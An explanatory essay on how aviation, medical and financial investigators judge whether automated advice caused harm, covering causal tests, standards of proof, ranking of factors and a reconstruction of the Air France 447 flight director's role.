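# How accident investigators assign causation when automated advice shaped a human decision

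## Who investigates, and what they are asked to find

An airline pilot climbs because a collision-avoidance display commands a climb. A doctor gives the dose that a treatment-planning program calculated. A trader sends an unusually large order to the market after dismissing a warning about its size. If harm follows in any of these cases, it results from a person's choice about how to respond to a machine's output. The output may have decided that choice, or the person may have done the same without it. Investigators in aviation, medicine and finance judge such cases under different rules and for different purposes, which affects what a later reader can learn from their findings.

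### Advice and control

Automated advice is machine output that a person may accept or reject before acting. It can be a recommendation, a calculation, a warning or a command on a display. The person who acts on it or against it is the decider. Unlike an automatic system, which goes ahead unless somebody stops it, advice changes nothing until somebody acts. The same computation can serve as advice or as part of an automatic system. A flight director, for example, calculates the pitch and bank that an aircraft needs and shows them as command bars in front of the pilot. A pilot who flies by hand and follows the bars is taking advice. Once the pilot engages the autopilot, the same commands move the controls directly.

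Some familiar cases involve automated control as well as advice. A driver who supervises a car that steers and brakes for itself has no recommendation to weigh. The car is in control, and the driver's contribution to a crash is usually a failure to step in, although an alert telling the driver to take the wheel is advice. A trader who picks an execution algorithm (software that cuts a large order into small pieces and times their release) makes a real decision, and any recommendation or warning on the screen at that point is advice. The algorithm then sends its orders without further approval, which is control. Supervised automation is still useful for comparison, since investigators and juries have had to decide how much the person and the machine each contributed to such accidents. It is weaker evidence about advice, because a supervisor who fails to intervene has not endorsed anything.

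### Cause, blame and liability

The definitions that apply most widely come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport. ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), the rulebook for aircraft accident investigation under the Chicago Convention of 1944, defines causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident, and contributing factors as those whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe. Investigators can therefore call something a contributing factor without asserting that it produced the accident. An older definition, which ICAO circulated in a working paper for a 2008 meeting, was stricter. It defined a cause as something whose removal would have prevented the occurrence or reduced the injuries. This is close to the but-for test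 in law, under which a factor is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it.

Under the current definitions, neither label implies fault or liability. Blame is a judgement that somebody should have acted differently and deserves criticism or discipline for it. Legal liability is an obligation to pay damages or exposure to a penalty. A person can cause harm without deserving blame, and an employer can be liable for someone else's act.

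A near miss over the French Alps shows how much these can differ. On the evening of 8 February 2007, a Tupolev airliner climbing out of Lyon met an Algerian Air Force C-130 transport flying the opposite way, and the two passed 0.4 nautical miles and 100 feet apart. The Swiss Federal Aircraft Accident Board's *Final Report Nr. 2037* (2012) traces the event to a trainee controller in Geneva, who had handed the C-130 over to the Marseille radio frequency some five minutes early, forgot about it, and cleared the Tupolev to climb through its level. When the trainee entered the new level, a conflict-detection tool correctly opened an alert window. The trainee clicked to accept the alert about a second later, without taking in what it was about. The window closed, and the tool had no way to reopen it. It had opened at the far right of the screen, where the trainee had chosen to put it, while the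 conflict was developing on the left. It never appeared on the supervising coach's screen.

The board gave the cause as air traffic control forgetting about an aircraft. It listed two contributing factors: the trainee and the coach could not see the same information, and the C-130's crew did not react to the resolution advisories, the onboard collision-avoidance system's commands to climb or descend. (These commands count as advice because the crew still has to fly the manoeuvre, even though international procedures require the crew to follow them at once unless that would endanger the aircraft.) The board's safety recommendation, however, dealt only with the alert tool. It said that the coach should see what the trainee sees, the window should open near the conflict, and unresolved alerts should stay on the screen. Formal responsibility lay with the coach, who under the training rules answered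 for safety as if personally handling the traffic. The board declined to take a view on blame or liability.

The sentence on the cause does not mention the alert. The board thought the off-centre window might explain the mistaken click and included it in its analysis and recommendation, but left it out of both the cause and the list of factors.

The pilots' federation IFALPA wants reports to replace "causes" with "contributing factors". In *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), it argues that the media often read only the paragraph on causes, so a label with no legal weight ends up assigning blame in public. It lists Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Israel, New Zealand and Uruguay among the countries whose investigators never used "causes" or have stopped using it. IFALPA has an interest in the matter because it represents pilots, whom such paragraphs often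 name, but the Swiss case supports its complaint. The drawback is that, under ICAO's definitions, the change would replace a statement about what produced the accident with a statement about probabilities.

### Three kinds of investigator

Transport safety boards carry out no-blame investigations. Their stated purpose is to prevent a recurrence, and they leave fault and liability to others. ICAO makes prevention the sole objective. It requires states to keep the investigating authority independent of the aviation regulator, to separate its work from any proceedings over blame, and to give it unrestricted access to evidence. Witness statements and cockpit voice recordings may not be used for other purposes unless a designated authority decides that the case for disclosure outweighs the likely damage to this and future investigations. According to IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a glance*, the final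 report presents factual information, then analysis, then conclusions, which cover both immediate causes and deeper, systemic ones.

Annex 13 covers only aircraft, but boards for rail, road and sea accidents work in similar ways. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates all four kinds. The U.S. Code's *General authority* section requires it to establish the facts, circumstances and "cause or probable cause" of accidents. The probable cause is the main causal statement in its reports. *Investigation Procedures* (NTSB, 2022) authorizes investigators to issue subpoenas, take evidence under oath, enter accident sites and remove wreckage and records. Companies whose staff or products were involved may supply technical experts, but not lawyers or anyone who also represents claimants or insurers. No other agency takes part in deciding the probable cause.

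The no-blame purpose also shapes what these boards look for. Young (2024), in *The Role of Human Factors in Transport Accident Investigation*, treats human error as the starting point of a safety investigation. His example is a 2014 near miss in north-west England, when a lookout did not warn track workers of an approaching train. Investigators found that the design of the task and the equipment had influenced the lookout's performance, and they aimed their recommendations at that design. Leaving blame out also helps in interviews, Young says, because witnesses are more likely to trust an interviewer who makes this clear at the start. That trust matters a great deal when a case involves advice, because much of the evidence about why a person accepted or dismissed it must come from them. Young warns that witness evidence is never as definite as a fracture surface or a flight recording.

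Medicine has no single counterpart to a transport board. Hospitals review their own incidents, usually with only an employer's authority. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) comes closest. Under the *Health and Care Act 2022*, its task is to identify risks to patients and address them by improving systems and practices. The Act excludes from that purpose any judgement on blame, liability or whether a regulator should act against an individual. Risk is broader than the cause of one patient's injury, so a finding about risk may leave that cause open. According to HSSIB's *How we investigate*, courts do not usually admit its reports, and anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses protected material commits an offence. HSSIB can also enter premises, seize items and compel people to speak.

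Two other clinical sources have far weaker powers. Device-incident databases, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's, collect reports from manufacturers, hospitals and patients, and an entry may record only a suspicion that a device played a part. Expert missions visit at the invitation of a government or hospital, as teams from the International Atomic Energy Agency have done after radiotherapy accidents. These missions can produce causal accounts as detailed as an air accident report, but they depend on their hosts for access.

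Financial regulators, such as the Financial Conduct Authority in Britain and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in the United States, investigate to enforce rules. They can compel documents and testimony, which can support a case against the firm or the trader.

| | Transport safety boards | Clinical reviewers | Financial regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Preventing a recurrence | Reducing risks to patients | Enforcing rules and protecting markets |
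| **Powers** | Subpoena, entry, seizure of wreckage and records | HSSIB: entry, seizure, compulsory interviews. Databases and invited missions: no power to compel | Compulsory documents and testimony; fines and bans |
| **Protection of witnesses** | Under Annex 13, statements and recordings off limits for other uses, with exceptions | HSSIB: strong, with criminal penalties for disclosure. Elsewhere it varies | Limited; testimony can support enforcement |
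| **Form of finding** | Causes, contributing factors or both, with recommendations | Risks and recommendations; in databases, unverified reports | Breach of a named rule, with a penalty |

### Why NTSB reports stay out of damages suits

An NTSB accident report may be the fullest account of a crash, but the U.S. Code bars litigants from using any part of it, as evidence or otherwise, in a civil action for damages over a matter the report mentions.

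In *Federal Accident Investigations* (2018), Rosa, a US Justice Department trial lawyer writing in her own name, traces the bar on using reports in court to a compromise from the early years of aviation. The Department of Commerce began investigating air crashes in 1926. It published a few full reports but kept the rest secret after the industry objected. Officials argued that pilots would not talk if their accounts became public, since the department could not subpoena them, and that lawyers would use the reports to win damages from airlines and manufacturers. This position became untenable after the 1931 crash that killed the football coach Knute Rockne, when investigators issued a series of conflicting explanations and had to retract them. In 1934 Congress required a public report on the probable cause of every fatal air accident and gave investigators subpoena power. As part of the same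 compromise, it barred the reports from being used in court.

*Testimony of Board Employees* (2014), the NTSB's rules for staff whom litigants want as witnesses, is also meant to keep the Board impartial and prevent its opinions from unduly influencing litigation. Litigants may use the investigators' factual reports, and investigators may testify about what they found, by deposition or in writing, but may not offer opinions. Courts have made a similar distinction between fact and opinion since the 1960s, and Rosa finds that most still do. In one Georgia case, the plaintiffs offered to reword their complaint so that it no longer named the NTSB, but the judge refused because the allegation would still have drawn on the Board's conclusions. The distinction has become harder to apply since the Board began to combine facts and probable cause in a single document, and in 2018 a Louisiana court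 struck out one such report entirely.

In a lawsuit over a pilot who followed a faulty display, the jury can see the recorded data on what the display showed, but not the Board's judgement of how much the display contributed to the accident. The parties' own experts have to argue that question, and the court may reach a different conclusion from the Board's.

*Joshi v. National Transportation Safety Board* (2015), a federal appeals ruling by the D.C. Circuit, involved no automated advice, but it shows how a safety investigation and a lawsuit can treat the cause of the same crash differently. Georgina Joshi and her four passengers died when her aircraft crashed near an Indiana airport in 2006, and the NTSB attributed the accident to her actions on the approach. Her father sued the government, alleging poor staffing, training and weather information in air traffic control. The Justice Department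 settled, writing in a letter that it would have contested the claims at trial but that a court could find controller negligence to be "a cause of this unfortunate crash". He took the letter to the NTSB, together with an engineering study that pointed to interference from a second aircraft, but the Board kept its finding. The D.C. Circuit declined to review that finding, holding that a probable cause has no legal consequences. The court accepted that the kinds of harm he described, including damage to reputation and finances, were real, but classed them as practical rather than legal. IFALPA complains of much the same gap between the legal and practical effects of a finding.

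### Why financial regulators find breaches

When a financial regulator closes a case against a firm or a trader, it publishes an order or notice stating which rules they broke, because that is what it has to prove. If a rule requires a broker to keep adequate controls over the orders it sends to market, the broker is in breach as soon as those controls become inadequate, even if no bad order ever gets through. The regulator must show that the controls fell short, but it doesn't have to show that better ones would have stopped a particular loss. The size of the loss may still affect the penalty. Many cases also end in a settlement, where the two sides have little reason to agree on facts beyond those needed to establish the breach.

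Regulators sometimes study causes directly. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published a joint reconstruction of how it unfolded. Enforcement notices are more common and have a narrower aim. A notice may record to the minute which warnings appeared on a trader's screen and which the trader dismissed, but still leave open whether a clearer warning would have stopped the order.

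## How a factor is judged to be a cause

Most findings of cause depend on judging what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether a clearer warning would have stopped a trader's order. To apply the but-for test, an investigator supposes that one factor was absent while everything else stayed as close as possible to what it was, and asks whether the harm would still have followed. Courts and safety boards use the test widely, although many boards never define their terms. The test usually gives a clear answer about a fractured bolt, but it is harder to apply to advice.

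### Where the but-for test runs into trouble

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates air, sea and rail accidents without assigning blame, set out its method in *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008). The report reviews known problems with the but-for test, which counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. In one example, borrowed from the legal scholar Tony Honoré, two huntsmen fire at the same moment and kill a third person. If either bullet alone would have been fatal, the victim would have died without the other, so neither shot counts as a cause under this test.

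Advice creates the same problem whenever it agrees with what the person deciding already thought. Suppose a dosing program recommends too much of a drug, and the doctor had already settled on the same amount from memory. The doctor would have given that dose without the program, and would have followed the program without having made an estimate. Under the but-for test, neither the program's figure nor the doctor's estimate caused the overdose.

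To repair the but-for test, the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed that a factor is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. By this test, each bullet is a cause, and so are the program's figure and the doctor's estimate. The ATSB notes that Wright's test is more complex, leaves some problems unsolved and is not widely used. It also suggests that the problems with the but-for test mostly concern lawyers, who have to assign responsibility. But when advice is involved, they seem to matter to no-blame investigators too. These investigators need to know that the program's figure would have produced the overdose on its own, because the next doctor may have no estimate in mind.

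Omissions raise a different problem, because the list of things that did not happen is endless. A warning that never sounded may pass the but-for test, but so may the absence of a colleague who could have noticed the mistake. The ATSB counts an absence only where the missing thing would have been appropriate or relevant at the time. This is sensible, but an investigator who lists a missing alert as a factor has then already decided that the system should have given one. The but-for test can also miss two omissions that occur together. If an alarm fails in an empty control room, neither a working alarm nor a person in the room would have changed the outcome alone, so neither omission passes the test.

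The but-for test also counts too many factors as causes. In one of the ATSB's examples, a train driver arrives ten minutes late for work, the train leaves ten minutes late, and it collides with a bus at a level crossing. Had the driver been on time, there would have been no collision. The bureau excludes the lateness because being late does not increase risk. In another example, a crew takes off in a 25-knot crosswind, against a company limit of 20 knots, and hits objects that maintenance workers had left on the runway. Breaking the limit increased risk, and the collision would not have happened without it, but the two are otherwise unrelated. The bureau therefore also expects a factor to be "meaningfully related" to the accident. Its formal definition does not contain that condition, and investigators have to apply it by judgement. They would also need it when automated advice was sound.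 If a navigation program recommends a good road and a tree falls on the car, the recommendation passes the but-for test even though nothing was wrong with it.

### How the ATSB tests a factor

A contributing factor, in the ATSB's sense, must first be an event or condition that increased risk. One of three further statements must also be true of it:

- without it, the accident would probably not have happened;
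- without it, the consequences would probably not have happened or been as serious;
- without it, another contributing factor would probably not have occurred or existed.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) defines "probably" as a likelihood of more than 66 per cent. It took this definition from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 2007, having previously used 75 per cent. This is the bureau's standard of proof, the likelihood a causal claim must exceed before the bureau will state it. The ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* places the standard between the civil courts' balance of probabilities, which requires more than 50 per cent, and the criminal courts' proof beyond reasonable doubt.

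Investigators first test whether the factor existed, and then whether it influenced the result. The ATSB's *Analysis checklists* (2020) gives the questions for each step. The main question about influence is whether the result would have happened without the factor. Investigators also consider whether a plausible mechanism connects the two, whether similar factors have accompanied similar results before, and whether something else explains the result better. They list the evidence for and against in a table and judge how reliable each item is.

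Investigators can still list a factor that existed but fails the test for influence in their findings, as an "other factor that increased risk". This label may mean that the factor probably had no effect, or only that the evidence was not enough to tell. The badly placed alert window in the Geneva near miss, which the Swiss board listed as neither the cause nor a contributing factor, would have fitted this category.

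Investigators need evidence from the particular accident, not just general plausibility, to call something a contributing factor. After a Metro 23 aircraft crashed near Lockhart River in Queensland in May 2005, many experts might have thought that poor coordination between the pilots had played a part. But there was no cockpit voice recording, and the ATSB did not consider the evidence strong enough to reach the 66 per cent threshold for that flight. The same applies to automation bias, the tendency to accept machine output instead of checking for oneself. Research showing that it is common does not show that it affected a particular pilot on a particular flight.

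### Judging each link instead of the whole chain

The third statement in the definition allows the bureau to work backwards. Suppose a shift roster leaves a ship's first mate tired, the tired mate makes a mistake, and the ship runs aground. Courts, coroners and most safety boards would judge the roster by its connection to the grounding itself, which the ATSB calls the relative-to-occurrence approach. Under the ATSB's own link-by-link approach, the roster qualifies as a contributing factor if it probably contributed to the tiredness and the tiredness has already qualified as one.

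The bureau chose this for practical reasons. In 1983 a tribunal criticised its predecessor for giving a pilot's action as the only cause of an accident. The predecessor then switched to "significant factors", defined as those without which the accident would not have happened, but investigators generally took this definition to require near certainty. Technical faults and pilots' actions could meet that standard because they came just before the accident, but organisational failings rarely could, even though correcting them may do more for safety.

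The shortest chain involving advice has two links: the advice changed a decision, and the decision led to harm. Suppose investigators think there is a 70 per cent chance that the decider would have acted differently without the advice. (How they could arrive at such a figure is a separate problem.) Suppose also that, if the decider had acted differently, there is a 70 per cent chance that the harm would not have followed. The chance that the harm would have been absent without the advice is then:

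0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49

Each link is above 66 per cent, so the advice can be a contributing factor in an ATSB report, but the probability that it contributed to the harm falls just short of the balance of probabilities. The decision is one link from the harm, at 70 per cent, and meets both standards. A body that judges every factor against the accident will therefore tend to name the person who acted and leave out the advice, even when the evidence for each link is equally good.

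The combined figure of 49 per cent depends on two assumptions. One is that the second 70 per cent describes only the situations in which the advice changed the decision. If the two 70 per cent figures were estimated separately, the combined figure could be anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent. For example, a pilot with plenty of time might have been more likely both to choose differently without the advice and to escape the danger by doing so. If investigators do not know how much time there was, the two chances rise and fall together, and the combined figure is higher than 49 per cent. The other assumption is that the advice could lead to the harm only through this decision. If it also reassured a colleague who would otherwise have stepped in, the total is higher again.

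The figures fall quickly as a chain gets longer.

| Links between the factor and the harm | Each link at 70 per cent | Each link at 80 per cent | Each link at 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| 2 | 49 | 64 | 81 |
| 3 | 34 | 51 | 73 |
| 4 | 24 | 41 | 66 |

A software fault that made the advice wrong is three links from the harm, and a supplier's failure to test for the fault is four. If each link has a likelihood of 70 per cent, there is only a 24 per cent chance that proper testing would have prevented the injury. The supplier's failure could still be a contributing factor under the Australian definition, and the ATSB accepts this consequence. It calculates that two links at 67 per cent each could give an overall likelihood as low as 45 per cent, and it can say only that the accident "may" not have happened without a remote factor. It adds that, in practice, many links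 are stronger than the minimum.

Readers can easily mistake a finding about one link in a causal chain for a finding about what caused the crash. The Lockhart River report found that weaknesses in the oversight by Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority contributed to its failure to detect problems in the airline's safety management. Those problems were several links away from what the crew did. After the report, the head of the authority publicly rejected the idea that the regulator had caused the errors on the flight deck, a claim that the ATSB said the report had not made.

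The Queensland coroner who examined the same accident objected on a more basic ground, that a numerical threshold suggests a precision unsuited to "the vagaries of human behaviour". The ATSB replied that the figure was only a guide to what "probable" means, and that any standard, including the courts' own, requires some estimate of likelihood. That is a fair answer, but it means the figures in the table above are only a guide too. The difference between 49 and 51 per cent is far smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of what a person would have done, so the calculations are useful for showing how much doubt builds up along a chain but not for deciding close cases.

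### How the NTSB singles out a probable cause

The NTSB judges a factor by whether it caused the accident itself. According to a 2000 RAND study of the agency, quoted by the ATSB, the NTSB's investigator's manual defines the probable cause as the conditions or events that "most probably caused the accident to occur" and without which the accident would not have happened. Most serious accidents have several factors that pass this but-for test.

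Choosing among the contributing conditions requires some other criterion. In Wright's account of the word "cause", also quoted by the ATSB, all of these conditions are causes, and "the cause" is shorthand for the one that matters most for the purpose at hand. People select it on grounds that are not causal. A safety board might give priority to the factor that was most unusual, came last, or was easiest to correct.

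Suppose a cockpit display gives a false reading, the pilot follows it without checking another instrument, and the aircraft hits a hill. The crash would not have happened if the display had been right or if the pilot had checked. Two boards could agree on everything that happened, yet one could call the missed check the probable cause and the display a contributing factor, while the other did the reverse. Each ranking would show which factor the board thought most important, without measuring how much the pilot and the display each contributed.

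The label "contributing factor" varies in meaning. Under the definition NASA used in 2006, removing a contributing factor would not by itself have prevented the event, so the factor fails the but-for test. The ATSB requires a contributing factor to pass that test, at least for its own link in the causal chain. The meaning of "probable" can vary even within one agency. The RAND study found that the more public attention an NTSB investigation attracted, the more certainty people demanded, sometimes approaching proof beyond reasonable doubt.

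Governments that wanted to keep the word "cause" gave ICAO their reasons before its 2008 meeting. Some thought that establishing a cause was fundamental because it guides prevention, and that findings would carry less weight without one. Another concern was that if no official body named a cause, interested parties would supply their own, which might be wrong. Naming a cause focuses attention, which helps when a single correctable fault dominated.

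The ATSB declines to rank factors because ranking requires more judgements from the investigating team, and because outsiders tend to read the order as a scale of blame. The RAND study supports the concern about blame. People involved in US air crash cases called the NTSB's findings a "roadmap to liability", even though the reports cannot be evidence in a damages suit. The ATSB prefers to set priorities by future risk, which may have little to do with the last accident. After a Boeing 747 ran off the end of a runway at Bangkok in 1999, its investigators found that the lack of grooves in the runway surface had not contributed, but still reported it as a safety problem.

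### Why-Because Analysis

Whether or not a board ranks the causes, its account of them may have gaps. Why-Because Analysis, a method developed by Peter Ladkin and Karsten Loer, is a way to find those gaps. In *Root Cause Analysis*, Ladkin (2012) describes how the analyst lists the relevant events and conditions and applies two tests.

The Counterfactual Test is a careful version of the but-for test, based on the work of the philosopher David Lewis. When a factor passes, the analyst draws an arrow from it to the result. The Causal Completeness Test then checks whether the factors found so far are enough to explain the result. They are enough if at least one of them would have been absent had the result not occurred; otherwise, a factor is missing. A finished diagram of an airline accident typically has 30 to 120 boxes.

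Ladkin and Loer's *Formalism Helps in Describing Accidents* applies a simplified version to the NTSB's finding on a DC-10 crash at Chicago O'Hare on 25 May 1979. The aircraft lost its left engine during takeoff, rolled over and crashed, killing everyone on board. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB said that improper maintenance had damaged the pylon that held the engine. When the engine and pylon separated, the left wing's slats, which are panels on the front edge that let a wing fly more slowly, retracted. The crew also lost their stall warning and the indicator that would have shown the slats on the two wings no longer matched. The left wing then stalled and the aircraft rolled.

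Written out as a chain, the listed factors fail the completeness test, because all of them could have been present without a stall. The loss of the warnings could not make a wing stall, because warnings affect only what the pilots know and do. The retracted slats did not make a stall inevitable, since simulator tests had shown that the pilots could control the aircraft above 159 knots, the left wing's new stalling speed.

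Ladkin and Loer found the missing fact in the body of the NTSB's report. The crew had followed the airline's procedure for an engine failure, which slowed the aircraft to 159 knots, and they had no way of knowing that this was now too slow. Adding their choice of speed completes the causal chain and explains why the lost warnings mattered, because the pilots would probably have flown faster with working warnings. The probable cause had left out this decision, which was how the missing information contributed to the accident. Including it would not have implied blame, since the crew were following the airline's procedure.

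The omission may also have affected the public debate about the aircraft. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, published a defence of the DC-10 that closely followed the probable cause and stated that the duplication in its stall-warning system exceeded industry standards. The defence did not mention that the pilots had flown a controllable aircraft into a stall because they had no stall warning. The NTSB did recommend fully duplicated warning systems where an aircraft's certification depended on the pilot being able to control it with mismatched slats, but its probable cause did not show why they were needed. Ladkin and Loer's argument that a complete statement would have improved the debate is more speculative than their argument that the statement was incomplete.

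Because the method uses the but-for test, it has the same trouble with the two huntsmen, although the completeness test would at least show that the death was still unexplained. Its answers are yes or no, and they depend heavily on the standard of proof. The ATSB reports that Ladkin required near certainty for each link and seldom reached organisational causes. Andrew Hopkins, who also worked link by link but required only that each link be more likely than not, regularly found them. Hopkins conceded that such factors are causes "only in a relatively weak sense".

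### Methods that map causes without ranking them

Some researchers think it is a mistake to search for a main cause. *Accident Analysis Models and Methods* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) summarises their argument. In a complex system, accidents can happen when people and machines each behave in ways that seem reasonable locally but together create a danger that nobody corrects. Removing one "root cause" leaves the rest of the system unchanged, so investigators should look for weaknesses throughout it.

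AcciMap, which Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1997, charts the factors behind an accident in layers. Physical events and individual actions go near the bottom, with the decisions of managers, companies and regulators above them, and arrows show which factors influenced which. Nancy Leveson's CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) analyses past events using her accident model, STAMP, which treats safety as a matter of control. The analyst examines each person, organisation and machine that was supposed to keep the process safe, what information each had, and why its actions made sense at the time. Neither method singles out one factor as the main cause. When automated advice shaped a decision, either analysis would include the person who made the decision, the program and the company that bought the program.

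Underwood and Waterson cite studies suggesting that systemic methods take more resources and specialist knowledge than simpler ones. Investigators using them may also need information from outside the organisation that had the accident, such as a supplier's confidential documents. Safety professionals who deal with liability may prefer a method that makes it easier to single out a root cause.

Ladkin objects to AcciMap on different grounds. Its arrows also depend on the but-for test, but the method gives no precise rule for applying it, so investigators rely on intuition. A box labelled "poor auditing" is too abstract to suggest a specific remedy, and two analysts can map the same accident with different causes. So even analysts who don't rank the causes still choose which ones to include. Ranking is compatible with Ladkin's own definitions, which define a contributory factor as a necessary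 cause that the analyst treats as secondary under an explicitly stated order of priority.

The ATSB combines the two approaches. It lays out its findings in the style of an AcciMap, but a factor must pass the bureau's own tests for existence and influence before it counts as contributing. By Ladkin's count, the Lockhart River chart has 25 boxes: one for the crash, four for the actions of individuals, eight for local conditions, and twelve for safety controls and the organisations responsible for them.

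## How investigators find out whether the advice changed the decision

It is usually harder to establish that advice changed a decision than that the decision caused harm, because nobody can observe what the person would have done without the advice. Investigators start with what they can recover: what the machine displayed, whether the person perceived it, and whether the person's action matched it. They then have to judge whether the advice made a difference.

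### The loss of Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams took 23 months to recover the flight recorders. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, describes the crash in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

At 2:10:05 UTC, the speed readings became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft against a stall. The captain was resting, so two copilots were in charge. The one in the right-hand seat, who was flying, pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. At 2:10:51, a stall warning started and sounded for 54 seconds. Neither copilot mentioned it, and the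 one flying kept holding the nose up. The aircraft stalled, and it hit the sea at 2:14:28.

For part of this time, the flight director was showing the pilot commands, which were advice because the autopilot was off. The crew should have switched the flight directors off, because false airspeeds can produce false commands, and both the Airbus and Air France procedures for unreliable airspeed include this step. Neither copilot called for the procedure, and the directors stayed on. Their bars disappeared when the data became invalid and came back by themselves when the operating conditions returned, whereas the autopilot would have stayed off until somebody pressed a button.

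### Reconstructing the display

The flight data recorder did not store the position of the flight director bars or the airspeed on the right-hand display. Investigators had to recalculate the commands from the flight director's modes and the airspeeds that fed it, but they knew the right-hand airspeed only in part. The right-hand probe froze at about 2:10:04, thawed at least once, and was clear for good by 2:10:46. Two icing patterns fitted the evidence equally well, so the investigators calculated the highest and lowest possible positions of the pitch bar. For two short periods, they could work out only the highest.

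| Bars visible (UTC) | What the flight director was set to do | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2:10:08 | Hold the cruise altitude | The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 |
| 2:10:17 to 2:10:21 | Capture the cruise altitude | By 2:10:23 the aircraft was climbing at 6,000 feet per minute |
| 2:10:26 to 2:10:36 | Climb at 6,000 feet per minute | The bar at first called for nose down |
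| 2:10:42 to 2:10:43 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute | The bars vanished again after about a second |
| 2:10:47 to 2:11:40 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute | The stall warning started at 2:10:51 |

The aircraft was already climbing steeply before the flight director targeted a climb, so the flight director did not start the climb. At 2:10:26, it took on a target climb rate that matched the rate the pilot's own inputs had produced. If the flight director influenced the pilot, it did so later, by making it seem right to keep the nose up.

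### Whether the pilot saw the commands and followed them

The cockpit voice recording is the main evidence of what the crew perceived, but neither copilot mentions the flight director on it, even to call out a change of mode. The BEA was not sure that they noticed the bars disappearing and reappearing, and thought they probably did not know the mode had changed. The pilot may therefore have seen the bars but thought they were guiding the aircraft back to level cruise when they were indicating a climb.

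The crew's silence about the advice is weak evidence either way. They also said nothing about the stall warning, which was far more prominent. A different alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before that warning, and the investigators thought it had saturated the crew's hearing.

The investigators plotted the calculated bar positions against the sidestick movements to see whether the pilot's actions matched the commands. The first command was nose down, and the pilot's inputs agreed with it. The command then changed to nose up. Meanwhile, the other copilot told the pilot to descend, and the pilot agreed but kept the aircraft climbing. After the stall warning started, the aircraft's symbol on the display stayed close to the bar and on average slightly above it, so the nose was, if anything, a little higher than commanded.

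That looks like a pilot following the bar, but there were other reasons to hold the nose up. The flight director's commands could have led the pilot to a pitch of about 12.5 degrees, the same figure pilots memorise for a stall warning just after takeoff. The pilot may also have believed the aircraft was flying too fast, because the airflow was loud, the airframe was shaking, and an arrow on the speed display showed acceleration. Either the memorised figure or this belief could have produced much the same inputs with no bars on the display.

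### How firmly the BEA worded its conclusion

In its account of the accident, the BEA, which left questions of fault to the Paris courts, called it likely that the pilot tried to track the flight director's bar and that the director "exerted an influence". In its section on cockpit design, it concluded that the director's automatic return, when the autopilot needed a deliberate action, "probably played a role in the accident". It reasoned that bars that vanish and come back look trustworthy because their return implies that the data are valid again. It also noted that the bars are green and sit in the centre of the display, while the change of mode appears in a separate place that a busy pilot may not read.

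The investigators are more cautious in the statement of causes. They first set out a sequence of six events, from the inconsistent airspeeds to the crew's failure to diagnose the stall, without mentioning the flight director. They then list explanatory factors, one of which is that the crew did not take the stall warning into account. They give six possible reasons for this, and the fifth is that the flight director's indications may have led the crew to believe their actions were appropriate.

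"Probably" and "may" can be consistent, because "probably" applies to the design of the system and "may" to a particular belief in the pilot's mind, which is harder to establish. But unlike the Australian bureau, with its 66 per cent, the report does not attach a likelihood to either word. A factor that only "may" have led to the missed warning would not count as contributing under the Australian definition, but it could under ICAO's looser one.

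The BEA recommended changes to the flight director even though it conceded that the crew might not have followed its bars at all. It asked the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to review whether a crew should have to act before the bars return, and to have the flight director either disappear or give suitable commands when a stall warning sounds. A display that directs pilots to raise the nose during a stall is a hazard to future crews, whether or not it influenced this one. The BEA also asked European and US regulators to require recording of the bars' position, and ICAO to require cameras facing the instrument panel, so that future investigators would not have to reconstruct what the bars showed.

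The trade press dropped most of these qualifications. AIN's headline, *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands*, is much firmer than anything in the investigators' conclusions.

### The substitution test

When investigators have no direct evidence of what a pilot was thinking, they can ask whether comparable people in the same situation would have acted the same way. This is called the substitution test. The BEA's human factors group applied it to the Air France crew to find out whether each response was peculiar to these pilots, common across the airline or likely in any crew. The remedy depends on the answer, because retraining two pilots does not address a mistake that most pilots would make.

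The group had evidence from earlier incidents as well as opinion. Between May 2008 and March 2009, Air France crews on similar aircraft had reported nine incidents of unreliable airspeed in cruise, and seven of the reports mentioned a stall warning. Crews in earlier events had often doubted the warning and repeatedly failed to apply the procedure, but none of those events had led to a significant departure from the flight path. The investigators concluded that other crews could well have ignored the first, brief stall warning, as this one did, but they did not extend that finding to the 54-second warning.

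To isolate the effect of the advice, investigators have to apply the test twice, once with the advice and once without it, and compare the answers. Suppose nine out of ten pilots would have held the nose up when the bars showed a nose-up command. That would make the pilot's response ordinary, but it would not show that the bars caused it, because perhaps nine out of ten would have done the same with no bars.

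Hindsight can distort both answers. Reviewers of flight 447 know that the aircraft was stalling, so the warning seems obviously genuine to them, and they may find it hard to believe that a competent pilot would disregard it. They may also begin their description of the situation with the stall warning and leave out the other alert, the stream of failure messages and the false speeds, which makes the pilot look unusual and the advice less important. Conversely, reviewers who know that a command was wrong may assume that it caused the wrong action, even when the person would have taken that action anyway.

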